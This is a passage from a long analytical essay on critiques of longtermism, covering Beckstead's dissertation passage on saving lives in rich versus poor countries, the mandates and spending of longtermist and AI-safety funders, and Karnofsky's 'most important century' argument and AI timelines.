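In practice other things are far from equal, above all the cost. Greaves and MacAskill put the price of saving a life with bed nets at about $4,000. Garrison, a commenter on *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*, objected that the passage leaves out that saving a life costs "orders of magnitude" more in a rich country. The table below compares bed nets with three assumed prices for saving a life in a rich country. The last column shows how many times more good saving a life there would have to do, including ripple effects, before a donor should prefer it.

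| Assumed cost of saving a life in a rich country | Lives that bed nets would save for the same money | How many times more good the rich-country life must do |
|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | 10 | More than 10 |
| $400,000 | 100 | More than 100 |
| $4 million | 1,000 | More than 1,000 |

If ripple effects are much larger than direct benefits, as Beckstead suspects, then they would have to differ between rich and poor countries by about the same factor. Average income in rich countries is very roughly 50 times that in the poorest. If ripple effects were proportional to income, bed nets would be the better choice at the two higher prices but not at the lowest.

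The bottom row is probably closest to the choice most donors face, because rich governments already pay so much to save a life. On those figures, the usual advice to give to poor countries still holds by a wide margin. But nobody knows whether ripple effects scale with income. They might scale with innovation instead, and rich countries may lead in innovation by far more than 50 times. Defenders who point to the cost have a good reply, but both their reply and the passage depend on a guess about ripple effects.

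Appealing to cost also doesn't help when the cost is the same for everybody. Suppose a hospital ship has one dose of a drug and two patients of the same age who are equally ill, one from Norway and one from Malawi. Both will go home if they recover. The passage implies that it would be substantially better for the world if the Norwegian got the dose. Beckstead could consistently say that the ship's doctor should toss a coin, because he leaves justice out of his argument, but he would still have to count a win for the Malawian as a substantial loss. This case meets the passage's condition of "other things being equal", and readers who find the passage repugnant are usually reacting to something like it.

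### How Torres used the passage

Torres quoted the passage in a short book and announced the book on a forum for effective altruists in *Were the Great Tragedies of History “Mere Ripples”?* (Torres, 2021). Torres quoted it again in the July 2021 essay in Current Affairs, promising to give it in full. That quotation keeps "other things being equal" and omits only the opening words, "To take another example", which show that the passage followed an earlier example.

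The quotation is therefore accurate, but Torres wrongly introduces it as a claim that "we should actually care more about people in rich countries". A health service that vaccinates nurses first in an epidemic does so because it expects healthy nurses to save other people, not because it cares more about nurses. Beckstead's argument has the same form, although the benefits he has in mind are much more remote and nobody can check whether they arrive.

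Torres then says that Greaves, another longtermist, has explicitly endorsed Beckstead's view. As quoted in Current Affairs, Greaves says that there is a clear place for moving resources from the affluent West to the global poor, but that "something else may be better still". She doesn't say that this would be saving people in rich countries. In her paper with MacAskill, the main candidates are AI safety, pandemic preparedness and watching for asteroids.

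The charge of white supremacy appears near the end of the essay. Torres writes of critics who might suggest that longtermism supports "what Frances Lee Ansley calls white supremacy", and gives Beckstead's passage as the reason. Ansley is a legal scholar who uses the term for a political, economic and cultural system in which white people overwhelmingly control power and resources. Her definition covers much more than the racism of people who openly believe that white people are superior. The essay gives her name but not her definition, so most readers of the magazine probably took the words in their ordinary sense. (The short book did define the term.)

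The charge of white supremacy is at least arguable in Ansley's sense of the term. Most people in rich countries are white and most people in poor countries are not, and Torres points out that colonialism is one reason many of those countries are poor. A donor who acted on the passage would wrongly move help from poor countries to rich ones. Dylan Balfour, who called the dissertation excellent in a comment on Belfield's response, thought the scholarly sense of the term could apply to the passage, but insisted that this didn't make Beckstead a white supremacist.

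Another reader, commenting on *Were the Great Tragedies of History “Mere Ripples”?*, asked what would follow if the poor people were white and the rich people weren't. Beckstead's reasoning would then favour someone in Singapore over someone in Moldova, so race plays no part in it. But a policy can strengthen a racial hierarchy without mentioning race, and Ansley's definition is meant to cover such policies. The same reader's harder question was why the health services of rich countries, which spend far more on their own citizens than on foreigners, don't count as white supremacist too.

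A charge about how a system works also needs evidence that the idea has affected the system. Torres doesn't name any grant or aid programme that went to a rich country because of Beckstead's argument. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the co-director of the Cambridge centre, wrote under Belfield's response that he had found nothing in the longtermist literature that builds on the passage. He was defending colleagues, so he is an interested party, but a critic could refute him with a single example.

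### What defenders get right and wrong

Balwit complained that Torres had built a very serious accusation on three sentences from a 198-page thesis, and that Ord's praise for the thesis might have been for any of the other 197 pages. Ó hÉigeartaigh likewise called the passage a paragraph on one page. Both are right that the passage is short, and Balwit is right about Ord, but Beckstead returns to the idea on page 72. He repeats there that saving lives in poor countries may have substantially smaller ripple effects, and adds that people wouldn't normally give this difference much weight when deciding which lives to save. He uses it to show how accepting his argument might change people's judgements.

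According to the acknowledgements, MacAskill read every chapter, and the philosophers Derek Parfit and Jeff McMahan gave feedback as committee members. All three had the chance to object to the example, but philosophers regularly approve dissertations whose conclusions they reject, so this doesn't prove that any of them agreed with it.

Balwit also makes the passage sound milder than it is. She writes that Beckstead claims saving a life in a rich country is "potentially more instrumentally important". "Instrumentally" is her word, but it fairly describes his argument, which is entirely about effects on other people. She also replaces his "substantially" with "potentially". Beckstead was tentative about whether the claim was true, but he was describing a large difference.

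Belfield answered the charge without quoting the passage. He argued that longtermists who fund scientists in rich countries do so to help future generations, much as people who fund malaria vaccine research do so to help future patients. A longtermist who had put Torres's book on a course syllabus then posted the passage in the comments under Belfield's response and called it "very objectionable". The commenter thought such a troubling conclusion needed strong evidence and a warning that the reasoning could lead people to neglect global poverty.

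Balfour looked up the surrounding pages and concluded that they didn't significantly change the meaning, but Ó hÉigeartaigh thought they did. He pointed out that in the twelfth century the same argument would have favoured people in what is now Turkey, which was far ahead in science, over people in war-ravaged Britain. He didn't accept the argument either, because inequality may make the world less stable. He also agreed that one could reasonably call the paragraph thoughtless. Some committed longtermists, then, rejected the passage when they read it, though a few comments can't show what most longtermists think.

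### Beckstead's giving and his career

Defenders also cite Beckstead's own donations. Julia Wise, who corresponded with him when he was a graduate student, wrote in a comment on Belfield's response that Beckstead was giving 10 per cent of his stipend to global poverty charities at about the time he wrote the dissertation. Balwit put his income at about $20,000 a year, so he would have given about $2,000 a year. By Greaves and MacAskill's figure for the cost of saving a life with bed nets, that is enough to save one life every two years.

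This is good evidence about his character. Few people with so little money give away a tenth of it, and someone who had contempt for the lives of the poor would be very unlikely to have given it to them. It also supports Wise's view that he knew how much cheaper it is to save lives in poor countries.

His own giving is much weaker evidence of how he ranked causes. He joined Giving What We Can in 2010, when it dealt only with global poverty, and the word "now" in the passage suggests that he changed his mind later, so he may have been keeping up an old commitment. He could also have believed the whole passage and still given to poor countries because saving a life there costs less. His decisions about other people's money are more informative, since the sums were far larger and choosing between causes was part of his job.

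By July 2013 he had been director of research at Giving What We Can and a summer analyst at GiveWell, which evaluates charities. He was a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism and had just become a research fellow at Bostrom's institute. He later worked as a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, and in 2022 he led the Future Fund, which made grants to improve humanity's long-term prospects. This career makes his dissertation more important to critics than an ordinary student's. Page 11 is still not a grant-making policy, and the main thesis gives a much better idea of what he would want to fund.

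He had second thoughts about parts of the dissertation almost at once. He told Muehlhauser that he wished he had said more about how people who want to do good should change their behaviour if his thesis is true. He also thought that even someone who mostly believes the thesis perhaps shouldn't devote too much effort to one kind of concern, because the thesis might be wrong. And he worried that his chapter on the failings of moral intuition had neglected the ways in which moral theories go wrong when they try to correct it. He didn't mention rich and poor countries in the interview, but that last worry applies to the passage, which uses a speculative theory to overrule an ordinary humanitarian judgement. (When Crary used the passage in 2023, she also took account of a later note by Beckstead.)

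But he kept the main thesis. His 2019 chapter "A Brief Argument for the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future", listed in the philosophers' directory PhilPeople, argues that the best available ways of doing good get most of their expected value from their effects on the long-run future. A critic who wants to show that an influential grant-maker put the far future first should quote this chapter or the thesis on page 1 of the dissertation. Both state that priority directly, without relying on a guess about which countries produce the largest ripple effects.

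The passage is an odd guide to Beckstead's priorities. He thinks that reducing existential risk is potentially the most attractive way to shape the far future, so a donor convinced by the dissertation would probably fund that rather than care for patients in Switzerland or Malawi.

Beckstead's argument might not lead someone to work on AI safety, though. The main threats he lists in his introduction are catastrophic climate change, future forms of bioterrorism, nuclear war and unspecified dangerous technologies. He also suggests improving education, science, politics and the moral upbringing of children. In the interview with Muehlhauser, he mentions AIs as possible successors to humanity and says that the work of Muehlhauser's and Bostrom's institutes on future challenges could play an important role. But a reader who accepted all five steps of his argument could reasonably spend a career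 on nuclear disarmament or on schools. To connect his philosophy to AI safety, critics have to look at the grants he later helped make.

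## Funders that say their aim is the long-term future

A funder's mandate is usually better evidence of purpose than a passage in a dissertation, such as Beckstead's on rich and poor countries, which did not commit anyone to spending money in a particular way. The funder chooses the words, publishes them so that donors and applicants know what the money is for, and then has to spend it accordingly. The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, a small grant-maker at the Centre for Effective Altruism, still held some donors' money when they closed the fund in 2026. In *Closing the LTFF*, they explained that donors had trusted them to use the money for the fund's purposes, and were careful to argue that the last grants would fall within its scope.

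Mandates also have weaknesses as evidence. Funders write them partly to attract donors and often make them broad enough to cover grants that staff want to make for other reasons.

### The stated aims

The Future Fund is the critics' best example. FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund* (February 2022) gives the fund's purpose as backing ambitious projects "in order to improve humanity's long-term prospects". The fund planned to give at least $100 million that year and thought it could give up to $1 billion. Its interests included AI safety, pandemics, better institutions, relations between great powers and economic growth. When a reader asked about growth, the team replied that it had a more robust interest in neglected existential risks but thought the growth projects were good "from a longtermist POV". Beckstead led the four-person team, which included MacAskill, so two of the philosophers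 whom critics quote were helping to spend the money under a mandate that matched their philosophy. The fund collapsed with Bankman-Fried's company before the end of the year.

The Long-Term Future Fund lasted much longer, from 2017 to 2026, but handled far less money. Manifund's *Long-Term Future Fund*, an undated profile on a site for charitable projects, says the fund aims to "positively influence the long-term trajectory of civilization" through grants on global catastrophic risks, especially AI and pandemics. The fund also aims to "promote, implement, and advocate for longtermist ideas", which goes further than the Future Fund's wording by making the spread of the philosophy part of the fund's purpose.

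In June 2021, Karnofsky announced in *Open Philanthropy's New Co-CEO* that he would share the top job at Open Philanthropy with Alexander Berger. Berger took charge of global health, farm animals, scientific research and criminal justice. Karnofsky kept AI, pandemics and efforts to recruit people who wanted to safeguard the long-run future. Staff tended to judge grants on Berger's side by how much they improved health or wellbeing, and grants on Karnofsky's side by roughly how much they improved the chances of a "very long-lasting, positive future". Karnofsky acknowledged that evidence for the longtermist work was often thin and that some of its key premises might not become clear for decades.

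In 2021, the main foundation funding AI safety said publicly that it judged AI grants by their effect on the very long run. This is stronger evidence about the funder than anything critics have drawn from Bostrom's calculations.

Open Philanthropy had also given a simpler reason for the same work, one that requires no view about people a million years from now. Its *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a description of the programme that refers readers to a case from May 2016, cites misuse, accidents and harm to society, which might "reach the level of global catastrophic risks".

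A one-sentence statement of purpose is less useful for understanding the Survival and Flourishing Fund, because its donors can follow different judgements. Under its S-Process, evaluators rank projects, and each donor decides which evaluators to follow and how closely. According to *Closing the LTFF*, the S-Process has distributed more than $100 million, some of it through a separate programme called Lightspeed Grants. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, ran the Longtermism Fund with Giving What We Can, but by November 2023 it had become the Emerging Challenges Fund.

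### From "longtermism" to Coefficient Giving

Open Philanthropy has changed its labels several times since 2021, giving a reason each time.

| Date | Old name | New name | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | Near-termism | Global Health and Wellbeing | The old name suggested that this work didn't value future generations |
| 2023 | Longtermism | Global Catastrophic Risks | AI and engineered or natural pandemics could threaten many people soon |
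| October 2025 | Potential Risks from Advanced AI | Navigating Transformative AI | Some people thought the funder opposed AI in general, and the programme was wider than risk |
| November 2025 | Open Philanthropy | Coefficient Giving | It now worked with many donors |

The 2023 name change matters most here. Berger (2024), in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, wrote in a footnote that the old name no longer suited AI and biological risks, which "aren't only 'long-term' issues". Given the word "only", Berger wasn't saying that the long term had stopped mattering. The team that recruited people to the field also changed its name. Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building* gives the team's former name as "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)", so the change removed both movements from its title.

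Many people inside effective altruism assumed that organisations were moving away from the word "longtermism" for publicity reasons. Barnes (2023) listed several that had done so in a November forum post, *Tom Barnes's Quick takes*, and guessed that worries about public relations explained almost all of the change. He thought it would be "somewhat deceptive" to change the label for that reason if the motives stayed the same. He also objected that the new label hides the difference between killing 99 per cent of humanity and killing everybody, which matters enormously to longtermists.

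Berger's review gives this suspicion some support, because it shows that he was worried about appearances and so had good reason to drop an unpopular word. He planned to hire a new head of communications and revise how Open Philanthropy presented itself, and he wanted more independence from the effective altruism "community and brand". He also regretted not objecting to a grant for Wytham Abbey, a large house near Oxford that the movement bought for events, because he hadn't foreseen how much an "effective altruist castle" would harm other people's reputations.

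But the case for a change of view is stronger than Barnes allowed. Claire Zabel led the recruiting team when it still had "longtermism" in its name. Zabel (2023), in *EA and Longtermism*, argued that people no longer needed effective altruism or longtermism to put existential risk first, because AI had advanced so far that they and their families might die. She wrote the memo in July 2022, several months before Bankman-Fried's fraud made the movement notorious, and published it in June 2023. When Barnes raised publicity as the motive, Zabel pointed to the date she wrote it and said that it wasn't mostly a matter of PR for her. She had also come to expect powerful AI sooner.

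The memo still reads as longtermist, though. Zabel offered it as a hypothesis about how longtermists could have more impact "by their lights", and much of it is about attracting people who find the philosophy off-putting. She seems to have believed that the danger was near and that saying so would bring in more recruits. She also gave honesty as a reason for the change, since it felt "a bit dicey" to introduce people to effective altruism while expecting them to end up working on existential risk, a practice Gleiberman had criticised.

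It is unclear whether the new wording was better publicity. David Moss, whose organisation Rethink Priorities tests such messages, commented under Barnes's post that he knew of no study that directly compared the two approaches.

Open Philanthropy's standards offer a rough way to check whether the nearer danger alone could justify the spending. In 2024 its bar for health grants was about $50 per extra year of healthy life, so $1 billion had to buy 20 million years. If AI killed eight billion people who each had 40 years left, 320 billion years of life would be lost. To match the health grants, $1 billion of AI safety work would have to lower the risk of this by about 0.006 percentage points (20 million ÷ 320 billion).

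Greaves and MacAskill's guess of 0.001 percentage points falls short of that bar by a factor of about six. If the chance of catastrophe were 5 per cent instead of their 0.1 per cent, the same proportional cut in risk would exceed the bar by a factor of eight. A funder can therefore use the 2023 label sincerely, but the label makes most sense for somebody who thinks the danger is fairly large. Berger wrote that recent progress had led him personally to expect more transformative results from AI and to put more weight on avoiding bad ones.

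He also explained that after the Future Fund collapsed, Open Philanthropy cut its estimate of future spending on catastrophic risks by more than half, which meant that each extra dollar should achieve more. It decided to aim to double its own spending on this work, which used to be called longtermist, over the next few years. It also scaled back its donations to charities recommended by GiveWell to $100 million a year.

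The 2025 changes are weaker evidence about longtermism. According to Open Philanthropy's *AI Program Update* (2025), the AI programme kept its priorities and its way of choosing grants. Open Philanthropy said it concentrates on the worst outcomes because markets neglect safety, competition pushes companies to underinvest in it, and governments have been slow. None of these reasons depends on a vast future population. But Open Philanthropy also wrote of improving "humanity's trajectory" and, in a footnote, of the risk that humanity might miss "the highest-upside outcomes", which is close to its earlier language.

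The new name for the whole organisation seems to have had little to do with either philosophy. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) explains that outsiders confused Open Philanthropy with better-known organisations and with Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Staff also thought "Open" no longer fitted because the organisation published much less about its decisions than before. The mission stayed the same, and Coefficient Giving still divides its money among several "worldviews" instead of following one moral theory.

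### The fellows in Washington

A funder's aims matter more when its money reaches people who write laws. In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an investigation of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology experts in government offices and think tanks. Politico reported that Open Philanthropy had effectively created Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows.

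The reporting on salaries and placements was solid. Open Philanthropy's money funded the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows. Three senators who were leading the work on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licences for companies building advanced AI. His fellow had come directly from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and for two congressional committees. These arrangements were legal because a 1970 law lets nonprofits pay for such posts.

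Politico also found an August 2022 document about choosing fellows, in which Open Philanthropy said it would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts". It also said the programme valued "ideological diversity" and didn't expect fellows to hold any particular worldview. By the time of the investigation, Horizon's fellowship page no longer had this language.

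The article inferred from these facts that the network was pushing Congress towards long-term dangers and away from present ones, such as bias, misinformation and threats to privacy. It also suggested that leading AI companies might benefit. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that licences would protect the few companies able to meet the conditions. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had co-written a White House document on people's rights and AI, thought Congress might act on AI only once and would waste the chance on speculation. Financial and personal ties gave some support to these concerns. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Karnofsky was married to Anthropic's president.

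Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship had no policy goals, didn't screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk and didn't direct fellows to particular offices. He didn't answer when asked how much of Horizon's current funding came from Open Philanthropy. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said it had played no active role in screening, training or placing fellows. He argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden rich companies most, because smaller ones weren't building anything so dangerous. (An Anthropic co-founder had publicly opposed licensing that June, though OpenAI's chief executive had urged it.)

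Some offices described more routine work than the headline implied. Young's fellow had a limited role in AI policy and focused on biotechnology. The Senate Commerce Committee's fellow had worked largely on a law about semiconductors and science. Blumenthal's office wouldn't say whether his fellow was helping with the licensing plan.

The investigation shows that fellows had access, which is good reason to demand disclosure, but not that any of them changed a bill because of a belief about the far future. Part of the trouble is that "long-term" has two meanings. Politico used it for dangers from AI systems that nobody had built yet, which could arrive within a few years. In longtermism it means thousands or millions of years. A Senate aide who fears that a future model will help terrorists make a virus is worried about the long term only in Politico's sense.

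In late 2025, the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* examined the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays reporters' salaries at outlets including Bloomberg, NBC News and the Guardian. Open Philanthropy was the center's largest donor, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave it between $100,000 and $1 million. Its fellowship programme grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025. The Examiner read the fellows' articles and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects.

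But the articles it described were mostly about harms already happening: chatbots and self-harm, deepfakes, cheating, biased models, and data centres' electricity use. Raji and Venkatasubramanian feared that longtermist money would crowd out these subjects. The Tarbell Center's director said that fellows and newsrooms had complete editorial autonomy. Even if donors liked the coverage because it made AI look dangerous, the list is poor evidence of a preoccupation with the far future.

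### How much AI safety money is longtermist

Published totals allow a rough estimate of these funders' giving, though it depends heavily on what one counts. In May 2025, Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* put the programme's total at more than $450 million, in over 320 grants. The Long-Term Future Fund gave just under $35 million in more than 820 grants over its whole life, according to its parent organisation, EA Funds. Adding the $100 million from the S-Process brings the total to about $585 million. This excludes the Future Fund, because some of the money it promised was never paid and grantees had to return some of what they received.

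A strict sceptic of the critics' case would count only the Long-Term Future Fund, which kept its longtermist mandate until it closed, and would arrive at the low figure. A critic could reach the high figure by counting every AI grant that Open Philanthropy ever made, on the grounds that it once called the whole programme longtermist.

| Spending in the total | Low figure | High figure |
|---|---|---|
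| The three philanthropic sources, $585 million | 6% | 83% |
| The same, plus an equal sum from governments | 3% | 41% |
| The same, plus twice the philanthropic sum from companies | 1.5% | 21% |

The sums for governments and companies are assumptions, chosen to show how quickly the share falls. *A genealogy of AI safety* found that government funding overtook philanthropic funding in about 2023, so the second row is probably more accurate than the first for recent years. Companies employ many safety researchers but seldom separate spending on them from other research spending, and people disagree about which of their work counts as safety research.

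The figures also depend on other choices. Counting the S-Process donors as longtermists would raise the high figure in the first row to 100 per cent, because the sum includes no other philanthropy. The recruiting programme has given at least another $440 million, in over 1,270 grants, though it also covers biosecurity. Including it would widen the range in the first row to between 3 and 90 per cent. Some money may also be counted twice, since funders give to one another. For example, Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy — General Support* records about $4 million for Longview in December 2023.

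The high figure reflects history more than current mandates. The *Transformative AI Fund*, which replaced the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) in 2026, has a different purpose. EA Funds says its main focus is "reducing global catastrophic risks from advanced AI systems". The fund may also support work on digital sentience or on making the future flourish, but EA Funds expects such grants to be a small minority. *Closing the LTFF* acknowledges that the old fund, despite its broadly longtermist remit, had in practice become mostly an AI fund some years earlier.

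AI is also a smaller part of the biggest funder's giving than its critics tend to suggest. Coefficient Giving (2025) reports giving more than $4 billion in total, of which $450 million, or about 11 per cent, went through its AI programme. Roughly the same amount went through its recruiting programme. The remaining 78 per cent or so went to global health, farm animals, science, housing, pandemics and other causes.

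GiveWell announced that Coefficient Giving would set aside $175 million in 2026 for the global health charities GiveWell recommends. Coefficient later raised that to $1 billion, calling the increase a one-off. BusinessDay's *The money is changing. Africa's institutions should be ready for it* reports, from an interview with Berger, that Coefficient's annual giving passed $1 billion last year and that he expected it to grow by half this year, to about $1.5 billion. If that forecast already included the extra $825 million, GiveWell's charities will get about 67 per cent of the total, or about 43 per cent if it did not. Counting grants for farm animals and other health work would raise both figures.

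The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported in 2025 that donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna had given more than $300 million on Coefficient's advice, also mostly to global health.

A longtermist who thought the long-term future was far more important than anything else would be unlikely to divide the money like this. Torres could reply that the funder is hedging between moral theories, and that the AI grants may still come from the longtermist part. That was largely true in 2021, when Open Philanthropy divided its two portfolios along these lines. But in that case critics should describe the funder as partly longtermist, which is less alarming than a funder that gives almost no weight to people alive today.

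### From funder to grantee

Even a purely longtermist funder can pay people who have never thought about the far future. A critic who infers a grantee's beliefs from a funder's stated aim needs evidence that the funder chose grantees who agreed with it, shaped their work afterwards, or shared staff with them.

Some grants openly select for people who believe in longtermism. Open Philanthropy gave the researcher Rose Hadshar $163,830 over two years for "projects related to longtermism", so she was probably interested in the subject. Most AI grants don't select for that belief. Open Philanthropy also gave $547,452 for a benchmark at Carnegie Mellon University and $100,000 for a professor's research on controlling AI systems. An engineer who cared only about the next product cycle could do either project.

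The 2022 document about the Horizon fellows is the best evidence of selection in a political programme, because it made shared interests relevant. It is still weak evidence of longtermism, since someone can be interested in global catastrophic risks because she fears a pandemic in her own lifetime.

Luke Muehlhauser left the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and went on to run Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance. He says most of his team's money goes to developing talent and basic knowledge, and that his staff spend almost no time promoting particular policies themselves. He also says they have funded hundreds of people who disagree with them about fundamental premises, including whether AI could cause a global catastrophe. Muehlhauser has an obvious interest in this account, but Berger gives examples that others can check. Open Philanthropy funded both a paper suggesting that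 language models could help amateurs develop new pathogens and a RAND study that found no added risk of a biological attack. It also gave the Forecasting Research Institute a prize for work that strongly challenged its own thinking on AI.

If anything, some longtermists have complained that funders discriminate against them. A grant-maker close to the field argued that hardly anyone who had shaped AI safety could still get Open Philanthropy's support, citing Bostrom and Yudkowsky among others. He blamed Moskovitz's ties to the Democratic Party and concern for his own reputation. He admitted that he was speculating, and said that Open Philanthropy had funded almost everyone on his list, directly or indirectly, as recently as 2022. Open Philanthropy's Muehlhauser has answered in general terms that most guesses about why it turned something down are wrong, but he confirmed that Good Ventures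 had ruled out funding some right-of-centre policy advocacy.

If the complaint is even half right, it undermines the simple inference, because the funder would have been avoiding the most visible longtermists, perhaps while its own staff still agreed with them. If critics treat that avoidance as concealment, neither funding Bostrom nor refusing him could count against their theory. The position has also changed since the complaint, which named Lightcone, an organisation run by Oliver Habryka, among those that couldn't get the money. In 2026 *Closing the LTFF* listed Moskovitz among the donors to the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new fund that Habryka had started.

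A funder's influence after the grant is harder to see. In the spring of 2023, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $15.5 million to spend at its chief executive's discretion. RAND denied that any funder could affect its conclusions. That April, a RAND researcher sent a proposal for AI licences to members of a network of policy groups and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff. Politico juxtaposed the grant and the proposal, but the researcher was already a well-known effective altruist and may have promoted the proposal without any encouragement from the funder.

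Funders can influence what people say without giving them instructions. One reader began a reply to Zabel's memo by saying that people who may want grants have a reason not to disagree with funders in public. The informality of the grants probably makes this worse, because applicants who don't know how they will be judged have good reason to sound like the people deciding. An advocate who had run an AI policy organisation complained that the main AI safety funders used no formal criteria for most governance applications. He sent his criticism to the five largest institutional donors in advance and said that none of their corrections changed that point.

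Another critic within the field thought Open Philanthropy had used its influence to make people more cautious. He believed it had steered talent towards model testing and voluntary company commitments, and had discouraged some campaigners from explaining the danger bluntly to politicians. He acknowledged that it may have considered those campaigners too inexperienced. If he is right, Open Philanthropy did influence the public case for AI safety, but it pushed that case towards respectable policy work and away from talk of humanity's ultimate fate.

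The evidence of shared staff is stronger. The same advocate checked the LinkedIn profiles and official biographies of people making AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He found nobody who had made grants at a traditional foundation. Six people had worked for charities outside effective altruism, one of them as a fundraiser for a decade, but essentially all the teams' grant-making experience came from inside the movement. The Long-Term Future Fund treated this overlap as an advantage. *Closing the LTFF* explains that the fund relied largely on people who spent most of their time on the kind of work it wanted to fund and only a minority of their time making grants.

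Outsiders are right to worry that a group this close-knit can easily pass along its assumptions without noticing. But the census recorded where grantmakers had worked, not whether they were longtermists, and it excluded the far larger number of people they fund.

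## Holden Karnofsky's essays on the most important century

In 2021 Karnofsky published *The Most Important Century*, a series of essays on his blog, Cold Takes. He argued that what people do about AI in this century could shape the whole galaxy for billions of years. Funders usually state their aims in a sentence or two and leave out the reasoning, but Karnofsky explained his at length. Many of the technical reports he relied on came from Open Philanthropy, which he was running jointly with Berger at the time.

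Karnofsky started in a very different kind of charity work. He explained in The New York Times' *Ezra Klein Interviews Holden Karnofsky* (2021) that he co-founded GiveWell because he couldn't find a website that would tell him where a donation would help the most people. GiveWell recommended charities with strong evidence behind them. Open Philanthropy, which grew out of it, could also fund long shots, since one enormous success might make up for many failures.

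*Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023) describes how Karnofsky went from doubting that AI was important or risky to focusing his work on it. He was on Anthropic's technical staff by August 2025, according to the podcast summary *The most important century (with Holden Karnofsky)* (2025).

Karnofsky had close ties to Anthropic long before he worked there. In the acknowledgements to Cold Takes' *The "most important century" blog post series*, a short summary of the essays, he thanked his wife, Daniela Amodei, the company's president, for reading early drafts. He also wrote that a huge amount of his thinking came from Shulman, the researcher Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, Daniela's brother and Anthropic's chief executive. He called Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's work very influential too, though he said he hadn't engaged much with the earlier transhumanists. Critics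 who trace the case for AI safety to Bostrom can therefore cite Karnofsky in support.

### How automated research could lead to a settled galaxy

The argument runs in this order:

1. With enough technology, humanity's descendants could settle the galaxy and build a civilisation that lasts for billions of years.
2. Digital people, meaning fully conscious people made of software, could bring this about quickly, because they could copy themselves and run at high speed.
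3. AI that automates research could set off the same kind of growth. Karnofsky calls such AI PASTA, short for "process for automating scientific and technological advancement".
4. PASTA will more likely than not arrive this century.
5. People alive today may therefore be able to influence what kind of civilisation fills the galaxy, and who controls it.

Karnofsky bases his claim about growth on a feedback loop. For most of history, more food led to more people, who had more ideas for producing food. In his illustration, eight people have eight ideas, each of which multiplies the food supply by 1.5. The food supply can then support about 205 people (8 × 1.5⁸), who then have 205 ideas. The loop broke a couple of centuries ago, when extra resources began to make people richer instead of more numerous. AI systems that do research would restore it, because extra resources would produce more of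 them.

Karnofsky also argues that today's steady growth can't be normal. At 2 per cent a year, the world economy would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size in 8,200 years, or more than one economy the size of today's for every atom in the galaxy. So growth must eventually slow or collapse, perhaps after speeding up first. This shows that we live in an unusual period, but it doesn't show which of these will happen or when.

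Karnofsky thought the weakest point in the series was the assumption that AI could automate research completely. If AI did 99 per cent of the work, the remaining 1 per cent, such as running experiments or getting regulators' approval, might delay everything else. He replied that AI would need to automate only a few industries, such as computers, solar panels, mining robots and space probes, but admitted that he hadn't shown this convincingly.

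### The 2021 odds and the pace of progress in late 2026

Karnofsky based his forecast of when transformative AI would arrive mainly on a method by his colleague Cotra. She estimated when somebody could afford to train an AI model as large as a human brain on the hardest tasks people do. Another Open Philanthropy report based its forecast only on how long and how hard people had been trying to build such AI.

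| Chance of arrival | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, for transformative AI such as PASTA | More than 10% | About 50% | About 67% |
| The report that ignored the details, for artificial general intelligence | 8% | 13% | 20% |

Karnofsky described the report's figures as "not much lower" than his own. That is fair for 2036, but his figure for 2060 is nearly four times the report's, so anyone who accepted his estimate was relying heavily on evidence specific to AI.

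If transformative AI did arrive, Karnofsky gave at least a 50 per cent chance that humans would soon stop being the main force in world events. If that happened, he gave at least a 50 per cent chance that whatever replaced them could create a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation. Multiplying these by his two-thirds chance that transformative AI arrives gives about 33 per cent for the first outcome and 17 per cent for both. He summarised these estimates as a 15 to 30 per cent chance that this is the most important century in at least one of the senses he meant.

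Five years later his forecast for 2036 looks very cautious. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the independent evaluator METR examined internal data and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It estimated that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research, which is an early form of the loop Karnofsky described. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. PASTA would have to do essentially all of that work, and the equivalent in other sciences.

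Forecasts have also moved. *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (Digg, November 2026) reported that the Google DeepMind co-founder thought this milestone more likely than not to arrive within little more than a year. Legg helps run a company that builds AI, and his milestone may be easier to reach than automating all of science. But Benjamin Todd checked 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) and found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic, while AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred.

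Karnofsky's timelines matter to the dispute about motives because the sooner transformative AI arrives, the less anyone needs to think about distant generations to find it alarming. Even in 2021, he estimated about a 50% chance that it would arrive before someone who was then 30 turned 70.

### Which essays need the far future

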